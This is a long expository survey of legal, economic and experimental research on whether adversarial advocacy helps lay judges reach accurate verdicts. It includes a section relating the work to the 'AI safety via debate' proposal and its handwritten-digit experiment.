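# Adversarial trials and competitive debate as evidence about whether opposed advocates help lay judges find the truth

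## What opposed advocacy is, and how its accuracy can be measured

Opposed advocacy is a way of settling a dispute in which two sides, each committed to its own answer, present evidence and arguments to a third person, who then decides. Its best-known form is the trial in common law countries such as England and the United States. In competitive debate, teams argue an assigned side of a motion and adjudicators rank them. More recently, AI researchers have proposed using opposed advocacy to supervise AI systems. In all three settings, the person deciding often knows less about the matter than the advocates do, and it is an open question whether hearing them argue opposite sides brings that person closer to the truth.

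Legal scholars distinguish adversarial from inquisitorial trial procedure. Under adversarial procedure, the opposed parties gather and present the evidence, and a largely passive judge or jury decides. Under inquisitorial procedure, the court directs the search for evidence and the questioning of witnesses. Common law countries lean towards adversarial procedure, and continental European countries lean towards inquisitorial procedure. The fact-finder is whoever decides what happened, and may be a judge, a jury or a mixed panel. A lay judge decides without expert knowledge of the subject; jurors are the main example. An advocate is someone whose task is to win for an assigned side, whatever he or she believes.

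### One road accident, tried twice

In *A Comparative Law Experiment*, Murray (1998) had Harvard Law School students try the same simulated road accident case under American jury procedure and German civil procedure. Raymond Cluney sued Alfrieda Borak after the car he was riding in hit hers and he broke a vertebra. Cluney's driver admitted to the police that he had been doing 50 miles per hour where the limit was 25. Borak, who had faced a stop sign, was certain she had stopped and looked both ways. A neighbour, Christina Godard, had seen a car enter the crossing slowly without stopping.

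In the American version, the lawyers gathered the evidence. They worked from a full file of depositions (sworn questioning of the parties before trial), witness statements and medical reports. An investigator for Cluney had interviewed Godard and learned that she held a grudge against Borak, whose car had ended up on her lawn and who had never paid for the damaged shrubs. The judge knew too little before the trial to rule in advance on most of the disputes about evidence. The lawyers called and questioned their own witnesses, and cross-examined the other side's with statements that allowed only a yes or a no. Godard faced questions about her bias. Cluney's doctor appeared as his expert. Three jurors listened, then withdrew and returned a verdict without reasons.

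Under German procedure, the lawyers began with little more than their own clients' accounts and public records such as the police report. Their opening documents set out the facts in detail and named possible witnesses, so the judges could see what was in dispute. At a first hearing, the presiding judge questioned the parties directly and narrowed the case to three issues: Borak's driving, Cluney's own share of the blame (he wore no seat belt and rode with a driver who had been drinking), and the lasting effects of the injury. The judges decided to hear Godard and the police officer, and appointed Cluney's doctor as the court's own expert to answer four written questions. At the final hearing, the court first asked Godard to tell what she remembered, then asked more specific questions. The lawyers added a few mild questions.

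Nobody asked about the shrubs. Nobody had interviewed Godard beforehand either, because German lawyers are reluctant to talk to witnesses out of court. Kötz (2003) explains in *Civil Justice Systems in Europe and the United States* that a German judge would doubt the reliability of a witness who had spent long periods with counsel. The presiding judge and an assistant judge then decided the case and gave their reasons. They found the evidence about the stop sign unconvincing, but concluded that a driver who had really looked would have seen the other car coming down a straight, open street.

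Both trials awarded $10,000 and found Cluney one-fifth to blame. Murray regards the match as coincidental and draws no general conclusion from one simple case. The adversarial trial brought out a fact bearing on a witness's credibility that the German version did not. It also took about 32 hours of each lawyer's time (partly an estimate), compared with 8.7 and 10.5 hours under German procedure.

Neither label fits a real country exactly, and scholars disagree even about who gathers the facts in a German civil case. Bohlander (1998), in *The German Advantage Revisited*, summarizes the American scholar John Langbein's view that the German judge investigates the facts while counsel suggest lines of inquiry and nominate witnesses. Kötz doubts that "gathering" is the right word, because a German civil judge hears witnesses named by the parties, must accept any fact that neither side contests,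 and cannot bring in independent evidence. He therefore considers the German civil system adversarial too, although the judge has firm control when the parties' claims are tested. Criminal judges on the Continent have more freedom and may question a confession and call further witnesses.

Complex civil cases in the United States have become more judge-led, with judges now appointing experts and scientific panels and departing from the parties' plans for the trial. In *Reducing Disparities in Civil Procedure Systems*, Cavallini and Cirillo (2022) compare this change with a 2022 Italian reform that added adversarial features to a largely judge-led civil procedure. They argue for examining features one at a time, particularly the judge's influence over which facts the parties set out to prove and the method of examining witnesses at trial. Evidence about accuracy should be treated the same way,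 because a comparison of two countries mixes the effects of these features with those of differences in law, culture and the kinds of case that come to court. A finding about cross-examination also does not show who should collect the documents.

Most disputes never reach a fact-finder. Civil parties settle, and in the United States defendants commonly plead guilty in return for a lighter sentence, which can also produce errors. In Murray's exercise, the judge tried to broker a settlement before the jury trial, but the talks stalled with Cluney at $20,000 and Borak at $10,000. Tried cases are therefore a selected group, probably with a larger share in which the two sides read the evidence differently, and their error rate may not apply to disputes resolved without a trial.

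### AI debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a similar contest as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for a person to check directly. Two AI agents see a question and each states an answer, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The reward is zero-sum, so one agent's gain is the other's loss, and the agents improve by playing against each other. In the paper's example, one agent recommends Alaska for a holiday and the other recommends Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, and they go on until one of them has no reply that could change the judge's mind. The judge has to follow only this one line of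 objection and reply, rather than survey every consideration. After training, the system can answer without holding a debate.

The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as a question for experiment. They are interested in courts because in legal argument, too, experts explain details to judges and jurors who have no knowledge of the field. They call such human contests "a useful analogy" and expect that a better understanding of when legal argument does and doesn't lead to the truth would help in designing debates between machines. They note that the analogy is imperfect because a defence lawyer has to defend the client, whereas an AI debater in their scheme may choose which answer to argue for.

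### What a trial is for

Accuracy, meaning that the verdict matches what happened, is one of several aims of a trial. German law uses two standards of truth. In criminal cases, Kötz explains, the court looks for "material truth" and may introduce its own evidence to find it. In civil cases it settles for "formal truth", which is what the court believes on the evidence the parties chose to supply. On this view, a civil court has done justice if its decision fits the available evidence and the law, even if it knows that it has not heard the whole story.

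Fairness concerns how the parties are treated, especially whether each could put its case to someone impartial. Acceptance is separate, and means that the loser and the public are willing to live with the result. The student who played Cluney in Murray's exercise felt more vindicated by the jury than by the judges, whose questions he took for scepticism. The student who played Borak was more comfortable with the jury because she didn't know its reasoning and could put her loss down to chance. Such reactions matter if people are to bring their disputes to court, but they are not evidence about whether Borak stopped at the sign.

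A dispute also has to end, so appeal courts usually defer to the fact-finder's view of the facts, and American prosecutors cannot appeal an ordinary acquittal even if they are sure it was wrong.

Criminal trials also aim to protect the accused. The prosecution bears the burden of proof, meaning that it loses if the evidence does not settle the matter, and American jurors may not hold a defendant's silence against him. Such rules allow more false acquittals (of guilty people) in order to reduce false convictions (of innocent people), which can increase the total number of errors. Suppose a court tries 80 guilty and 20 innocent people. If it convicts 76 of the guilty and 4 of the innocent, it makes 8 errors. Under a stricter standard, it might convict 64 of the guilty and 1 of the innocent, making 17 errors. Many lawyers would prefer the stricter standard even though it produces about twice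 as many errors.

A person who uses AI debate to check an answer usually has no losing party to reconcile and no defendant to protect, so accuracy matters more than it does in court. A procedure that serves courts well for reasons other than accuracy may be of little use to that person.

### Measuring accuracy when nobody knows the truth

The accuracy of real verdicts is hard to measure because the verdict is often the best account of events that anyone has, and it can't be used to check itself. Murray met this difficulty even in a classroom exercise. Since nobody objectively knows the truth about a disputed event, he defined accuracy as the capacity to produce reasonable-looking results through a process that seems suited to finding the truth. He then judged the German procedure more accurate, although both trials had produced the same award and the German one had missed a grudge. He appears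 to prefer it because its judges give written reasons, which would allow an appeal court to catch a mistake that would stay hidden if a jury gave only its verdict. Another observer could give the missed grudge more weight, and the exercise offers no way to tell who is right.

Researchers use four substitutes for the truth: laboratory cases with known answers, a second opinion on the same case, later exonerations, and the random assignment of lawyers.

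In a laboratory case, the researcher fixes the answer beforehand, for instance by staging an event or writing the case file, and counts how often fact-finders reach it. Irving and colleagues did this with images of handwritten digits. Two programs with access to the whole image took turns revealing single pixels to a third program, the judge. One argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. When given six pixels picked at random, the judge named the right digit 59.4 per cent of the time. When the two opponents picked the six pixels, the program arguing for the correct digit won on 88.9 per cent of the images. This fell to 74.4 per cent when its opponent no longer had to name a wrong digit at the start.

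In an experiment like this, a researcher can change one rule and measure the effect on accuracy, which no court would allow. But the setting is unlike a real trial. The judge in this experiment was an image classifier, and the debaters' only advantage was that they saw more than the judge, whereas a real expert also understands more. Mock trials with students are closer to real ones, but the case files are short, nothing is at stake, and the experimenter chooses the mix of honest and false claims. A scripted case can still give a firm answer to a narrower question than whether the verdict was right. Murray's script gave Godard a grudge, so we can be certain that one procedure uncovered it and the other missed it, regardless of what Borak did at the stop sign.

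A second opinion makes it possible to study real trials. Typically the judge who presides over a jury trial records the verdict that he or she would have given, and researchers compare it with the jury's. When two fact-finders disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is wrong. Write e₁ and e₂ for their error rates and b for the share of cases in which both are wrong; the rate of disagreement is then

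d = e₁ + e₂ − 2b.

Researchers can observe only d, the rate at which judge and jury disagree. If they disagree in 20 per cent of cases, their error rates must add up to at least 20 per cent, even if nobody knows which verdicts were correct. The disagreement rate does not set a useful maximum. Each might be wrong in 10 per cent of cases and never in the same one, or each might be wrong in 40 per cent, with both wrong together in 30 per cent of all cases. Shared errors are fairly likely, since both have heard the same witnesses and may believe the same lie. Judge and jury must also form their opinions independently. In Murray's exercise, the jury foreman sat as assistant judge in the German version and knew the jury's sealed verdict while he deliberated a second time, so the matching awards are weak evidence even of agreement.

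Exonerations come closest to showing the truth in real cases. An exoneration is an official decision that clears a convicted person, usually on new evidence, and a collection of them shows which kinds of proof have misled courts. It can't provide an error rate, because exonerations happen only when somebody takes up the case and evidence that can settle it survives, which favours serious crimes and long sentences. False acquittals are rarely discovered because hardly anybody reinvestigates acquittals. Causes are also hard to identify. Mistaken eyewitnesses may appear in many exonerations, but judging how dangerous such testimony is also requires knowing how often eyewitnesses appear in sound convictions. A country may have more exonerations than its neighbour because its courts are worse or because more people there look for mistakes.

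Random assignment of lawyers addresses a narrower question, which is how much the advocate matters. Where courts assign defence lawyers by lottery or rota, different lawyers' clients should be alike on average, including in the share who are guilty, so in a large enough sample a gap in conviction rates reflects the lawyers' work. Suppose that one group of lawyers has 70 per cent of its clients convicted and another has 60 per cent. If the same share of clients is guilty in both groups, the two conviction rates cannot both match it, and the groups' error rates must add up to at least ten percentage points. The comparison cannot identify which verdicts were wrong, because the more successful lawyers may have won acquittals for innocent clients or for guilty ones. It also cannot show how the same clients would have fared under inquisitorial procedure, since they all went through the same system.

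## Models of competing advocates and the information they reveal

Because the truth behind a real verdict is so hard to establish, economists have conducted much of their debate about opposed advocacy using mathematical models, in which the modeller decides what happened. Each model is a game. The modeller specifies what each party knows, what it may show, what showing it costs and what the party wants, then looks for an equilibrium, a pattern of behaviour in which no party could do better by changing only its own actions. Such models can show what an argument for adversarial procedure has to assume, and how much accuracy a court loses when an assumption is false. They can't show how often real courts err.

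In most of this work, "inquisitorial" means a purer system than Germany's, usually one in which a neutral investigator searches alone. The models therefore compare two idealized systems. The examples below are simplified and use invented numbers, except where a figure is attributed to a paper.

### Evidence that a party can hide but not forge

Suppose a plaintiff's loss is equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $100,000, and he has an accountant's report that proves the exact amount. He can withhold the report but cannot alter it. If the judge awards $50,000 to a plaintiff who shows nothing, everyone with a larger loss will produce the report. The silent plaintiffs are then those with losses below $50,000, whose average loss is $25,000. A judge who notices this lowers the award for silence to $25,000, so plaintiffs with losses above that amount also produce their reports. This continues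 until the award for silence reaches zero. Every plaintiff with a loss to prove then does better by disclosure, meaning showing evidence that he could have withheld.

This result came entirely from the judge's suspicion, without an opponent, and that suspicion depended on her knowing that the plaintiff had a report and wanted a large award. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, find that competition between the parties may be unnecessary when the decision-maker is strategically sophisticated and well informed about the issues and what the parties want.

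Many lay judges do not fit that description. Suppose a judge believes whatever she sees and never asks what is missing. The plaintiff shows her a repair bill for $30,000 but withholds a record of the garage's later $12,000 refund. If the defendant also has that record, he will show it to reduce what he owes. In general, the defendant gains by presenting evidence against an estimate that is too high, and the plaintiff gains by doing the same when it is too low. They have nothing useful to add only when the estimate is correct, so the judge reaches the true figure without any insight into their motives.

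Competing advocates reveal what the other side leaves out only if their interests conflict. Two heirs who both want a high valuation of an estate would leave out the same documents, and hearing the second heir would add nothing. Milgrom and Roberts conclude that competition is not generally enough for an unsophisticated or poorly informed decision-maker to find the truth, but that sufficiently opposed interests can make up for her lack of sophistication or information.

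The argument also assumes that each side has the evidence that helps its case. If the defendant never learns of the refund, the naive judge awards $30,000. A sceptical judge has a related problem, since a silent plaintiff may be hiding a small loss or have lost his papers.

### When silence may mean ignorance

Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, models parties who may have no evidence to show. In a simplified version of his model, a claim is equally likely to be true or false. The plaintiff has a 0.8 chance of holding decisive evidence for or against the claim, and the defendant has a 0.4 chance. Each party shows its evidence if it helps their case and hides it otherwise.

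In 100 such cases, 50 claims are true, and the plaintiff proves 40 of them. The other 10 end in silence, because he has no evidence and the defendant would hide any that she had. Of the 50 false claims, the defendant disproves 20, and 30 end in silence. After mutual silence, the probability that the claim is true is therefore

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.6) = 0.25.

The judge rules for the defendant whenever both parties are silent and is wrong in 10 cases out of 100. A neutral investigator who finds decisive evidence with a chance of 0.6, the average of the two parties' chances, must guess in 40 of the 100 cases and gets 20 of them wrong.

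The adversarial judge does better because she can learn from a party's silence. A plaintiff with a true claim would probably have been able to prove it, so his failure to do so counts against him. In legal terms, the judge places the burden of proof on the party more likely to have the evidence. Shin argues that adversarial procedure has an advantage because it allocates this burden well. If each party has a 0.6 chance of holding evidence, silence is equally likely whether the claim is true or false. The judge then has to guess, errs in 20 cases out of 100, and has no advantage over the investigator.

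The example also shows what Shin calls increasing marginal returns to a party's information. Raising the defendant's chance from 0.4 to 0.5 prevents no errors, because the judge already rules for her after silence. Raising the plaintiff's from 0.8 to 0.9 halves the errors, from 10 to 5. For the neutral investigator, each increase of 0.1 prevents 5 errors wherever he starts, so he gains nothing from having knowledge concentrated in one place. In his full model, Shin finds adversarial procedure strictly superior even when the arbitrator is, on average, as well informed as the two parties.

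All of this depends on the judge knowing which party is more likely to have evidence. A judge who tosses a coin when both parties are silent errs in 20 cases out of 100, no better than the investigator. A judge who is wrong about which party is more likely to have evidence, and so rules for the plaintiff, errs in 30. Later laboratory experiments tested whether people draw the right inference from silence.

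Concealment causes errors even when the judge draws the right inference from silence. Suppose she could make both parties open their files, and that one party's chance of holding evidence does not depend on the other's. She would find decisive evidence in 88 cases out of 100 and guess wrongly in 6 of the other 12. Letting the parties hide evidence therefore adds 4 errors per 100 cases. The comparison with a lone investigator leaves this out because he never sees the parties' files.

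### Why two advocates may search harder than one investigator

The models so far take the chances of holding evidence as given. In practice somebody has to look for it, and Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) ask in *Advocates* who can be induced to do so. Their main assumption is that nobody can observe how hard a person has searched or pay for the search itself, so rewards can depend only on the final decision.

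Suppose a decision-maker can rule for the plaintiff, rule for the defendant, or choose a middle course. Searching for evidence on each side costs K and succeeds with probability x, independently of the other search. If only one search succeeds, the decision-maker rules for that side. If both succeed, the findings cancel out, and if neither does, she has no evidence, so in both cases she takes the middle course.

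The plaintiff's advocate receives a reward w if the plaintiff wins. If the defendant's advocate is also searching, the plaintiff's advocate wins with probability x(1 − x) if he searches and never if he does not. He will therefore search if w is at least K / [x(1 − x)], where K is the cost of searching. With K = 1 and x = 0.4, the minimum reward is about 4.17. He collects it 24 per cent of the time, so he receives 1 on average, which equals the cost of his search.

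A neutral investigator who has to search on both sides is harder to motivate. He could earn a reward for the middle course without searching, so he is paid w only if the ruling favors one side. Searching on the second side helps him when it produces the only evidence, with probability x(1 − x), and hurts him when it cancels evidence he would have found on the first side, with probability x². It therefore raises his chance of being paid by x(1 − 2x), so w must be at least K / [x(1 − 2x)]. In the example, that minimum is 12.5, three times an advocate's reward, and his expected pay is 6 for work that costs 2. The two advocates' expected pay totals 2. If x is one-half or more, no reward of this kind is large enough to make him search on both sides.

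The investigator in this model is unbiased, but he stops looking because a one-sided file leads to a clear decision while a complete file may lead to none, and because whoever pays him cannot distinguish a diligent search that found conflicting evidence from no search at all. This describes some investigations well, but it is less persuasive for a judge or inspector with a fixed salary and a professional reputation, especially if a superior can read the file and see which witnesses nobody interviewed. The case for advocates weakens to the extent that others can check the quality of a neutral search.

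Advocates may search harder for evidence, but they may also conceal what they find. *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures with Information Acquisition* (Kim 2014) compares the accuracy of the two systems for decisions with two possible outcomes, and finds that advocates exert more effort. *Centralized versus Decentralized Institutions for Expert Testimony* (Kim 2017) applies the same kind of model to expert witnesses and finds a trade-off. A litigant may consult an expert when the cost would deter the judge, but with the same amount of expert advice, a judge decides more accurately if the expert is her own. The value of using advocates therefore depends a good deal on the cost of evidence. If evidence costs little, a neutral judge would have collected it anyway, and the advocates mainly add concealment.

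### Selected samples

Decisive proof is rare. Much evidence is more like a statistical sample, with items that point in different directions, and each side picks which items to present. In *Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian*, Froeb and Kobayashi (1996) model a jury that is already biased before the trial and treats the selected evidence as a random sample. They find that the jury still reaches the decision it would have reached with full information, provided that both litigants choose to produce evidence.

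This is a surprising result, and the coin-tossing version of the model that Botelho (2001) describes in *Strategic behavior at trial* helps to explain it. Let p be the defendant's true degree of fault, represented as the chance that a bent coin lands heads. Both parties know p and the jury does not. Either party can toss the coin as often as it likes at a price c per toss. The plaintiff reports only the heads, h of them, and the defendant only the tails, t of them. The jury's leaning is equivalent to having already seen a heads and b tails, so its estimate is

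p̂ = (a + h) / (a + b + h + t).

Let the award be S times this estimate, and write N for the whole denominator. One more head raises the award by about S(b + t)/N² and costs the plaintiff c/p on average, since heads come up with chance p. One more tail lowers the award by about S(a + h)/N² and costs the defendant c/(1 − p). Each party goes on until the gain no longer covers the cost. Setting gain equal to cost for both and dividing one equation by the other gives

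(a + h) / (b + t) = p / (1 − p),

and therefore p̂ = p. The jury's leaning has dropped out, because the party it hurts has more to gain from further evidence and works harder to find it.

With p = 0.7 and stakes worth 100 tosses, a jury that starts from one imaginary head and four imaginary tails puts the defendant's fault at 0.20 before hearing any evidence. The plaintiff then reports about 14 heads and the defendant about 2 tails, and the jury ends at 0.70. If the jury instead starts with 12 imaginary tails, the defendant doesn't need to report any. The plaintiff does not find it worthwhile to report enough heads to overcome the jury's leaning, so the estimate ends at about 0.59. Froeb and Kobayashi therefore require both litigants to produce evidence.

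The cancellation can also fail under other assumptions. In a reply reported by Botelho, Farmer and Pecorino (2000) let the bias multiply the weight of evidence instead of adding to it, and let the scale of the arguments affect how jurors perceive them. Competition then no longer removes the bias and in some circumstances makes it worse. The coin example shows how a bias of this type can survive. If jurors count each of the plaintiff's heads as two, they arrive at 0.82 when the truth is 0.70, because the extra weight does not make the defendant produce any more tails per head. The same error results if jurors weigh everything equally but a toss costs the defendant twice as much as the plaintiff. Froeb and Kobayashi suggest that critics may have overstated the dangers of jury bias and of jurors' simple rules of thumb. That is fair for a jury with a mild leaning and two sides with equal means,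 but not for a jury that systematically discounts one kind of witness.

In later work, *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, Kobayashi and Froeb (2000) drop the assumption that jurors see long runs of evidence. They compare a court that relies on the most favourable item from each side with one that averages a neutral sample. The parties are better informed, but the inquisitorial court is neutral. They find that neither regime dominates the other.

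Opposed advocates can inform a court better than a neutral inquiry partly because of how the evidence is distributed. Suppose ten experts estimate the share of a loss for which the defendant is responsible. The true share is 0.50, and each estimate is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The plaintiff presents the highest estimate, the defendant presents the lowest, and the court takes the midpoint. An inquisitorial court averages all ten. Both methods are right on average, but the variance, the average squared distance from the truth, is 1/264 for the midpoint and 1/120 for the mean. The midpoint is more accurate because, when estimates are evenly spread, the highest and lowest indicate where the range begins and ends, and the others add little more than noise.

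The advantage disappears if the parties cannot choose from the same ten estimates. If each commissions five of its own, the variance of the midpoint rises to about 1/101, slightly higher than that of the mean of ten. The advantage also disappears if extreme errors are possible but rare, because each side then presents the court with the estimate that errs most in its favor.

| Ten estimates in total | Variance of the midpoint, as a multiple of the variance of the mean |
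|---|---|
| Evenly spread, both sides choose from the same ten | 0.45 |
| Evenly spread, each side chooses from its own five | 1.19 |
| Bell-shaped (normal), same ten | 1.86 |
| Heavier tails (double exponential), same ten | about 4.1 |

In the heavy-tailed case, adding more estimates makes the mean more accurate but not the midpoint. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2017), in *Strategic Sample Selection*, reach a related conclusion about an evaluator who sees only the most favourable of several observations. Stronger selection can help or harm her, depending on the shape of the distribution. It can harm her, for example, when the tails are thick enough. An adversarial court is therefore likely to work better when honest experts differ within known limits than when one expert's estimate may be far from all the others.

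Unequal search adds a bias. Suppose the plaintiff picks the highest of ten evenly spread estimates and the defendant picks the lowest of two. The plaintiff's figure averages 0.91 and the defendant's 0.33, so the midpoint averages 0.62 although the truth is 0.50. A court could correct for this by subtracting 0.12 if it knew how many experts each side had approached, but it cannot detect the bias if it sees only one expert from each side. Differences in wealth can easily make search unequal, and Demougin and Deffains, in *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, likewise find that what a party can afford limits investigation under adversarial procedure.

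### Costly exaggeration

The discussion so far has assumed that any evidence produced is genuine. Testimony and expert opinion are easier to distort, and *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony* (Emons and Fluet, 2011) lets the parties distort them at a cost. In its model, both parties know the true damages x, but the judge knows only that x follows a bell curve around a mean μ. Testifying costs a fixed amount γ. Claiming xᵢ when the truth is x costs a further κ(xᵢ − x)², so small distortions cost very little and large ones cost a lot, for example because experts charge more the further they depart from the truth. The judge understands all this and awards her best estimate of the damages.

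Under adversarial procedure, each party decides whether to testify. Emons and Fluet find that the two never testify together. If the true value x is within γ of the mean μ, both stay silent and the judge awards μ. If x is above that range, the plaintiff testifies and exaggerates upwards; if it is below, the defendant testifies and exaggerates downwards. The exaggeration starts at zero at the edge of the range and grows towards a limit of 1/(2κ). When a party testifies, each true value leads to a different claim, so the judge can infer the truth from the claim.

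Suppose the mean is $100,000, testifying costs $10,000, and κ is such that exaggeration never exceeds $10,000. If true damages are between $90,000 and $110,000, nobody testifies and the award is $100,000, an error of up to $10,000. A plaintiff whose true damages are $112,000 claims about $117,000 and receives $112,000. One whose true damages are $130,000 claims about $139,500 and receives $130,000. Exaggerating costs him money and gains him nothing, but if he claimed honestly, the judge would still make her usual deduction and award him less than his true damages.

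The inquisitorial judge in this model decides whom to hear, and those she calls must testify. If she calls one party, it exaggerates by the full $10,000 whatever the truth is. If she calls both, each exaggerates by half as much, because she gives each claim half the weight and a lie therefore gains a party less. In both cases she works out the true figure. Calling both incurs the fixed cost twice, so it is cheaper than calling one only when that cost is low compared with the cost of the lies.

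Emons and Fluet compare the procedures by the sum of error costs and testimony costs. The inquisitorial judge usually does better when accuracy matters very little, because she can refuse to hear anyone, or when it matters a great deal, because she can require testimony when the parties would have stayed silent. Adversarial procedure does better between these extremes because the parties testify only when the truth is far enough from the mean to justify the expense. When exaggeration costs a lot overall and testifying costs little, the inquisitorial judge does better regardless of how much accuracy matters. If accuracy is the only concern, the model implies that requiring the parties to testify is better than letting them choose.

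The judge can undo the exaggeration only if she knows what lying costs. Suppose she calls only the plaintiff and deducts the usual $10,000, but he has found an expert who will distort the evidence for half the normal price. He exaggerates by $20,000, so the award is $10,000 too high. As lying becomes cheaper, the exaggerations grow without limit. A procedure that makes lying expensive, as cross-examination is supposed to do, would therefore save the parties money and protect a judge who guesses the price wrong.

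### Competing interpretations of the same evidence

In *Adversarial Decision Making* (2016), Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz assume that no evidence is hidden or invented. Everyone has the same facts, and each side offers an interpretation of them. In their example of a merger trial, opposing economists predict prices after the merger, and a lay tribunal that could not have built either prediction itself must decide which is more credible.

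If the court can rank interpretations perfectly by how well they fit the evidence, competition forces both sides to offer the best one. If a plaintiff claims more than the evidence supports, the defendant can win with a lower figure that fits slightly better. The court reaches the same result as an expert inquisitorial court would, although it only has to choose between two proposals.

A court that makes mistakes in the ranking removes much of this pressure. In Froeb and colleagues' model the plaintiff wins with probability

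L_P^λ / (L_P^λ + L_D^λ),

where L_P and L_D measure how well each interpretation fits the evidence and λ measures the court's discernment. If the plaintiff's interpretation fits twice as well, he wins 50 per cent of the time when λ is 0, 67 per cent when it is 1 and 89 per cent when it is 3. Since a worse interpretation now has some chance of success, both sides move away from the best one and accept a lower chance of winning in return for a larger gain if they do win.

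If more extreme interpretations reduced each side's credibility at the same rate, the two sides' distortions could offset each other. Froeb and colleagues find that when the rates differ, the decision is biased in favour of the party with the less likely and more extreme interpretation. The bias shrinks with more evidence or when the court is better at telling the interpretations apart. This is directly relevant to lay judges because the bias arises even when judges have all the evidence and no leaning towards either side, and lack only expertise.

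### Does adding persuaders add information?

In *Competition in Persuasion*, Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017) study a more general case, with any number of persuaders and any mixture of interests. The persuaders start with no private information. Each chooses what inquiry to commission, and everybody sees the result.

Suppose 40 of 100 defendants are guilty, and a judge convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. A prosecutor who wants convictions commissions a test that flags all 40 guilty defendants and 40 of the 60 innocent ones. A flagged defendant is then as likely to be guilty as innocent, so the judge convicts all 80. She makes 40 errors, as many as if she had acquitted everyone without hearing evidence. If the defence then commissions a further test that separates the guilty from the innocent among those flagged, she convicts only the 40 who are guilty. Whenever the judge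 is in doubt, the side she would rule against gains from resolving that doubt, so in equilibrium none remains.

The defence could do this because the second test was available to it. Gentzkow and Kamenica show that, in general, the effect of competition depends on a condition of this sort. Each persuader must be able to bring about, alone and whatever the others do, any feasible outcome that is more informative than the current one. If this condition holds, competition cannot leave the judge with less information than collusion would, whatever the persuaders want. If it fails, competition can reduce the information she receives.

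Competition between advocates can fail to reveal information that is useful only in combination. Suppose that a deed is genuine if two code numbers match, and that each party has one of the numbers in its files. A single number reveals nothing about the deed. Neither party can change the outcome by opening its file while the other's stays closed, so both files can stay closed even though one party would win if both were opened.

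Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) show in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* that when disclosing verifiable evidence is expensive, one party's disclosure can discourage another's. A party that expects the judge to learn from other sources also expects her to come round to its view to some extent anyway, so it has less reason to pay for disclosure itself. The judge can then be worse off with an additional informant, so a court that hears too little evidence cannot safely assume that calling more witnesses will help. They find the opposite tendency when concealing or falsifying evidence costs money, and under some conditions one party's openness then encourages the other's.

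### Conditions that recur

Three conditions recur in these models: nobody can forge the evidence, the side it helps can obtain it, and the judge knows how the parties selected it. These conditions can partly substitute for one another. The naive judge in Milgrom and Roberts's argument doesn't need to know how the parties chose their evidence, because each side has all the documents and corrects the other. Shin's judge can manage with parties who know much less, but only because she can tell which of them ought to have known more. Emons and Fluet's judge can cope even with falsified testimony, but must know exactly what falsifying costs.

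Access to evidence is probably the condition courts can improve most. Depositions and requests for documents before an American trial narrow the gap between what a party knows and what its opponent can prove. The risk of forgery depends more on the type of evidence. A bank record is hard to fake, but a witness's memory or an expert's opinion is easier to distort, so trials that depend on such testimony are closer to Emons and Fluet's model than to Milgrom and Roberts's.

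The hardest thing for a judge to find out, especially a lay judge, is how the evidence was selected. A juror sees one expert on each side and cannot tell how many others the lawyers consulted and dropped. She would not need to know this if both sides had searched equally hard through the same material, but she usually cannot check that either.

The digit experiment by Irving and colleagues met the first two conditions by design, since both programs saw the whole image and neither could alter a pixel. These models would lead us to expect high accuracy under such favourable conditions, and the result is weak evidence about contests where the advocates can make claims the judge cannot check.

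## Experiments comparing adversarial and inquisitorial procedure

In the models in the previous section, advocates and judges work out what serves them best and do it. Since the early 1970s, psychologists and economists have put people in these roles in the laboratory and recorded what they do. Most experiments isolate one step of a trial, such as the lawyers' search for evidence or the witnesses' testimony, and only a few compare the final decision with a known answer.

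### Judges who expect a guilty verdict

One traditional argument for adversarial procedure is that it keeps a judge from making up her mind too early. Thibaut, Walker and Lind tested this in *Adversary Presentation and Bias in Legal Decision Making* (1972). College students acted as judges in a case about a tavern brawl and had to decide whether a man who had answered an assault with force had gone beyond lawful self-defence. The comparative lawyer Damaska describes the design in *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision*. The researchers wrote 50 short statements of fact, 25 suggesting that the force was justified and 25 that it was not. They led half of the students to expect that the defendant was guilty. In the adversarial version, two people sat at tables marked "prosecution" and "defense", and each read out the 25 statements that helped one side. In the other version, one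 person read out all 50, sorted into the same two groups.

Among students with no prior expectation, how the facts were presented made no statistically significant difference to the verdicts. Students who expected guilt found the defendant guilty significantly more often when a single person had read everything. The difference was largest partway through, when they had heard only the incriminating statements. Perhaps the second table reminded students in the adversarial version that another side was still to come.

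Damaska accepts this result but denies that it concerns accuracy. The case had no right answer, so the students who followed their expectation may have been correct. If 80 of every 100 defendants in evenly balanced cases are guilty, a judge who follows that expectation errs 20 times and one who sets it aside and guesses errs 50 times, although the law has good reasons to forbid judges from following it. He also points out that the students had no witnesses to assess and heard only statements they were apparently meant to accept as true, so the exercise resembled closing speeches more than the presentation of evidence. And since the facts were exactly balanced, a slight influence could decide the verdict. He suspects that the difference might have disappeared if the students had been told to convict only when they had no reasonable doubt.

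### Lawyers who search harder when the evidence is against them

The same researchers then studied lawyers instead of judges. In *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973) had 104 first-year law students act as lawyers in a similar case. In the case, two friends who gambled together met in a tavern. One knocked the other down and threw something at him, and the man on the floor stabbed his attacker with a piece of glass. The students had five opportunities to get facts by spending points that they had reason to save. Each fact took more points than the last, just as later leads in a real investigation take more effort to find. The students then chose which facts to pass on to the judge.

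Half of the students were partisans, who had to advance one party's interests and believed their pay depended partly on the verdict. The other half were neutral lawyers, who had to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision and whose pay did not depend on the result. The researchers also told each student whether the opposing lawyer was partisan or neutral. They set the share of facts bought by each student that helped the student's side at 25, 50 or 75 per cent.

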